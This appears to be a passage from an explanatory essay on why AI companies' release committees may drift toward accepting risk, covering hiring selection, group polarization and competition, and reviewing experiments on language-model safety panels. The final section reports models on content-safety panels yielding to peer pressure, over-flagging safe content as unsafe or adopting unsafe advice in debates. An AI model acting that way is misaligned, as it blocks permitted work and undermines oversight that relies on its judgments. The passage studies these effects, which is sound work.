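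Hiring is one way a company can come to accept more risk without group discussion changing anyone's mind. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, and five applicants estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. If only the two most optimistic join, the staff's average estimate is 4 per cent. They could sincerely approve a release that they would reject if they knew the true figure.

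Dissenters also face a coordination problem. If the company can replace anyone who objects, objectors lose their jobs and the release goes ahead anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die, but who also thinks quitting would hardly change the odds and enjoys the money and status in the meantime. The apparent OpenAI employee agrees that people justify their work by saying someone else would do it, but doubts that the company often fires people for worrying about extinction.

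This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the four-premise argument, and it accounts for companies that have no release committee. It explains restraint less well. Competition and pay gave Anthropic no obvious reason to stop the general release of its new advanced models in November 2026, although a company may also fear lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers after an accident. The two explanations can both be true, since hiring might create the initial leaning that discussion then strengthens.

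### Observations that would separate the explanations

A company could test whether the evidence on groups applies to its release committee by having each member cast a sealed vote after they read the papers but before they meet. It could also give the same papers to a second panel whose members vote without talking to each other.

| Observation | If discussion is the cause | If competition, pay and hiring are the cause |
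|---|---|---|
| Sealed votes compared with the committee's decision | The committee approves releases that most members would have refused | The decision matches the majority of sealed votes |
| Panel that meets compared with panel that doesn't | The panel that meets approves more | Both approve about equally often |
| A competitor releases a similar model | The gap between sealed votes and decisions remains about the same | The sealed votes themselves become bolder |

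With each vote, members would have to estimate the chance of serious harm and state the highest chance they would accept. A lower estimate might only reflect pooled evidence, but a rise in the chance they would accept would mean that members had become more willing to take risks.

Frontier releases are too rare for a simple comparison of approval rates. If panels that met approved 70 per cent of proposals and those that did not approved 50 per cent, researchers would need about 93 decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could detect an effect sooner by comparing each member's numerical judgements before and after meetings, or by including past cases and smaller decisions.

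### From laboratory groups to release decisions

Most experimenters studied students, while release committees consist of specialists, but this difference is probably the least serious. Mental-health teams shifted on clinical dilemmas, and judges' votes vary with their colleagues' politics, so expertise does not stop people from influencing one another.

A more important difference is that in most of the economists' experiments everyone knew the chance of winning, whereas a release committee has to estimate the risk, often from ambiguous tests. Discussion might make its members more confident that a worrying result is harmless, just as it pushed the French students toward more extreme readings of a text. Experiments with known odds cannot be used to estimate the size of that effect.

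In most experiments, the people who chose the gamble also bore any loss, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who had no say in its release. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) reviews studies in which human groups were more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. One of those studies traced the difference to groups paying more attention to consequences. A committee that expects a model to speed up medical progress might therefore accept more danger to a few people, but it could also be more alarmed by a disaster that might kill thousands.

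Finally, experimenters usually observe one meeting, while AI companies release model after model. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to face many high-risk decisions, "each time rolling the dice". If each of 20 releases carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 per cent. At 2 in 1,000, it is almost 4 per cent. If discussion led a committee to accept the higher risk each time, the total risk would nearly double, even though the shift would be too small for anyone to notice in a single meeting.

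A committee could accept too much risk and still have a good record. If each of a company's releases carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, it would have an 82 per cent chance of making 20 releases without one. Its committee could easily take that record as proof of good judgment, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

Competition can add to the drift. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies may accept small increases in risk over their competitors' models, and that these increases could accumulate. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model at the start, even though no committee approved a large increase.

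### When AI models deliberate

Companies increasingly use language models to detect unsafe content, sometimes in panels, so the same questions apply to groups of models. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results.

In the closest test of polarization, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, in which discussion had polarized French students. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of +1.5, and talked until they agreed. Across 24 versions of the experiment, which varied the model and the wording, the average moved by −0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. The agents compromised instead of polarizing, with a final average between 1 and 2 in 21 of the versions. Telling them to speak their minds made them talk two and a half times as much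 but hardly changed their ratings.

Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift toward accepting harm. They gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas where someone must harm one person directly to help more people, the odds of a more approving rating were about 80 per cent higher in groups. There was no significant change in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, which are closer to the decision to release a model.

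Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found a strong shift toward caution. Models judged whether content was safe, then judged it again after six simulated peers had either given the wrong answer or stayed silent. The models followed their peers about 75 per cent of the time when the peers wrongly called content unsafe, but only 17 per cent of the time when they wrongly called it safe. Peer pressure raised the average model's rate of false alarms from 56.5 to 87.5 per cent, and majority voting raised the panel's rate to 100 per cent. However, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, found that agents often adopted unsafe advice in debates where most of them favoured it, but never in neutral debates.

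Okada and colleagues also ran their foraging game with 800 copies of Llama 3.3, each told to be bold, neutral or cautious. The table compares the average location each type chose alone with what the pairs chose. Higher numbers mean more risk.

| Pair | Average when alone | Average in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two bold agents | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| One bold, one neutral | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| One bold, one cautious | 5.1 | 5.7 |
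| One neutral, one cautious | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Pairs with a cautious member took more risk because the cautious agents gave more ground than their partners, whereas cautious people gave less. Bold agents did not make one another bolder, which group polarization would suggest they do. The agents saw each other's choices but did not discuss them, so the result concerns compromise more than argument.

A group's makeup seems to matter a great deal. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), agents' average opinion on AI safety moved by only 0.02 points when none of them was biased, but by 1.49 at the highest bias setting. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that mixing different kinds of agents makes a group less likely to lock into a shared bias. A panel of identical copies offers little protection because copies tend to make the same mistakes, and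 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding more of them barely improved accuracy. In a mathematical model from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), if each exchange slightly raises the agents' confidence, they all end up near certainty wherever they began. Their initial lean would then not predict the outcome, although it often does with people.

AI may also influence human committees through members who consult a chatbot on their own. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of 4,088 Americans, conversations with language models moved people's views on a 0-to-10 scale by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between political parties, but the study found no sign that these conversations did. Different models had very similar effects, so members who consult different chatbots may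 not be getting independent advice.

Many of these experiments used models much less capable than the ones companies now have, and newer models may shift differently. Before relying on an AI panel's verdict, a company can give the panel the same case hundreds of times, with and without discussion, to measure which way it shifts.
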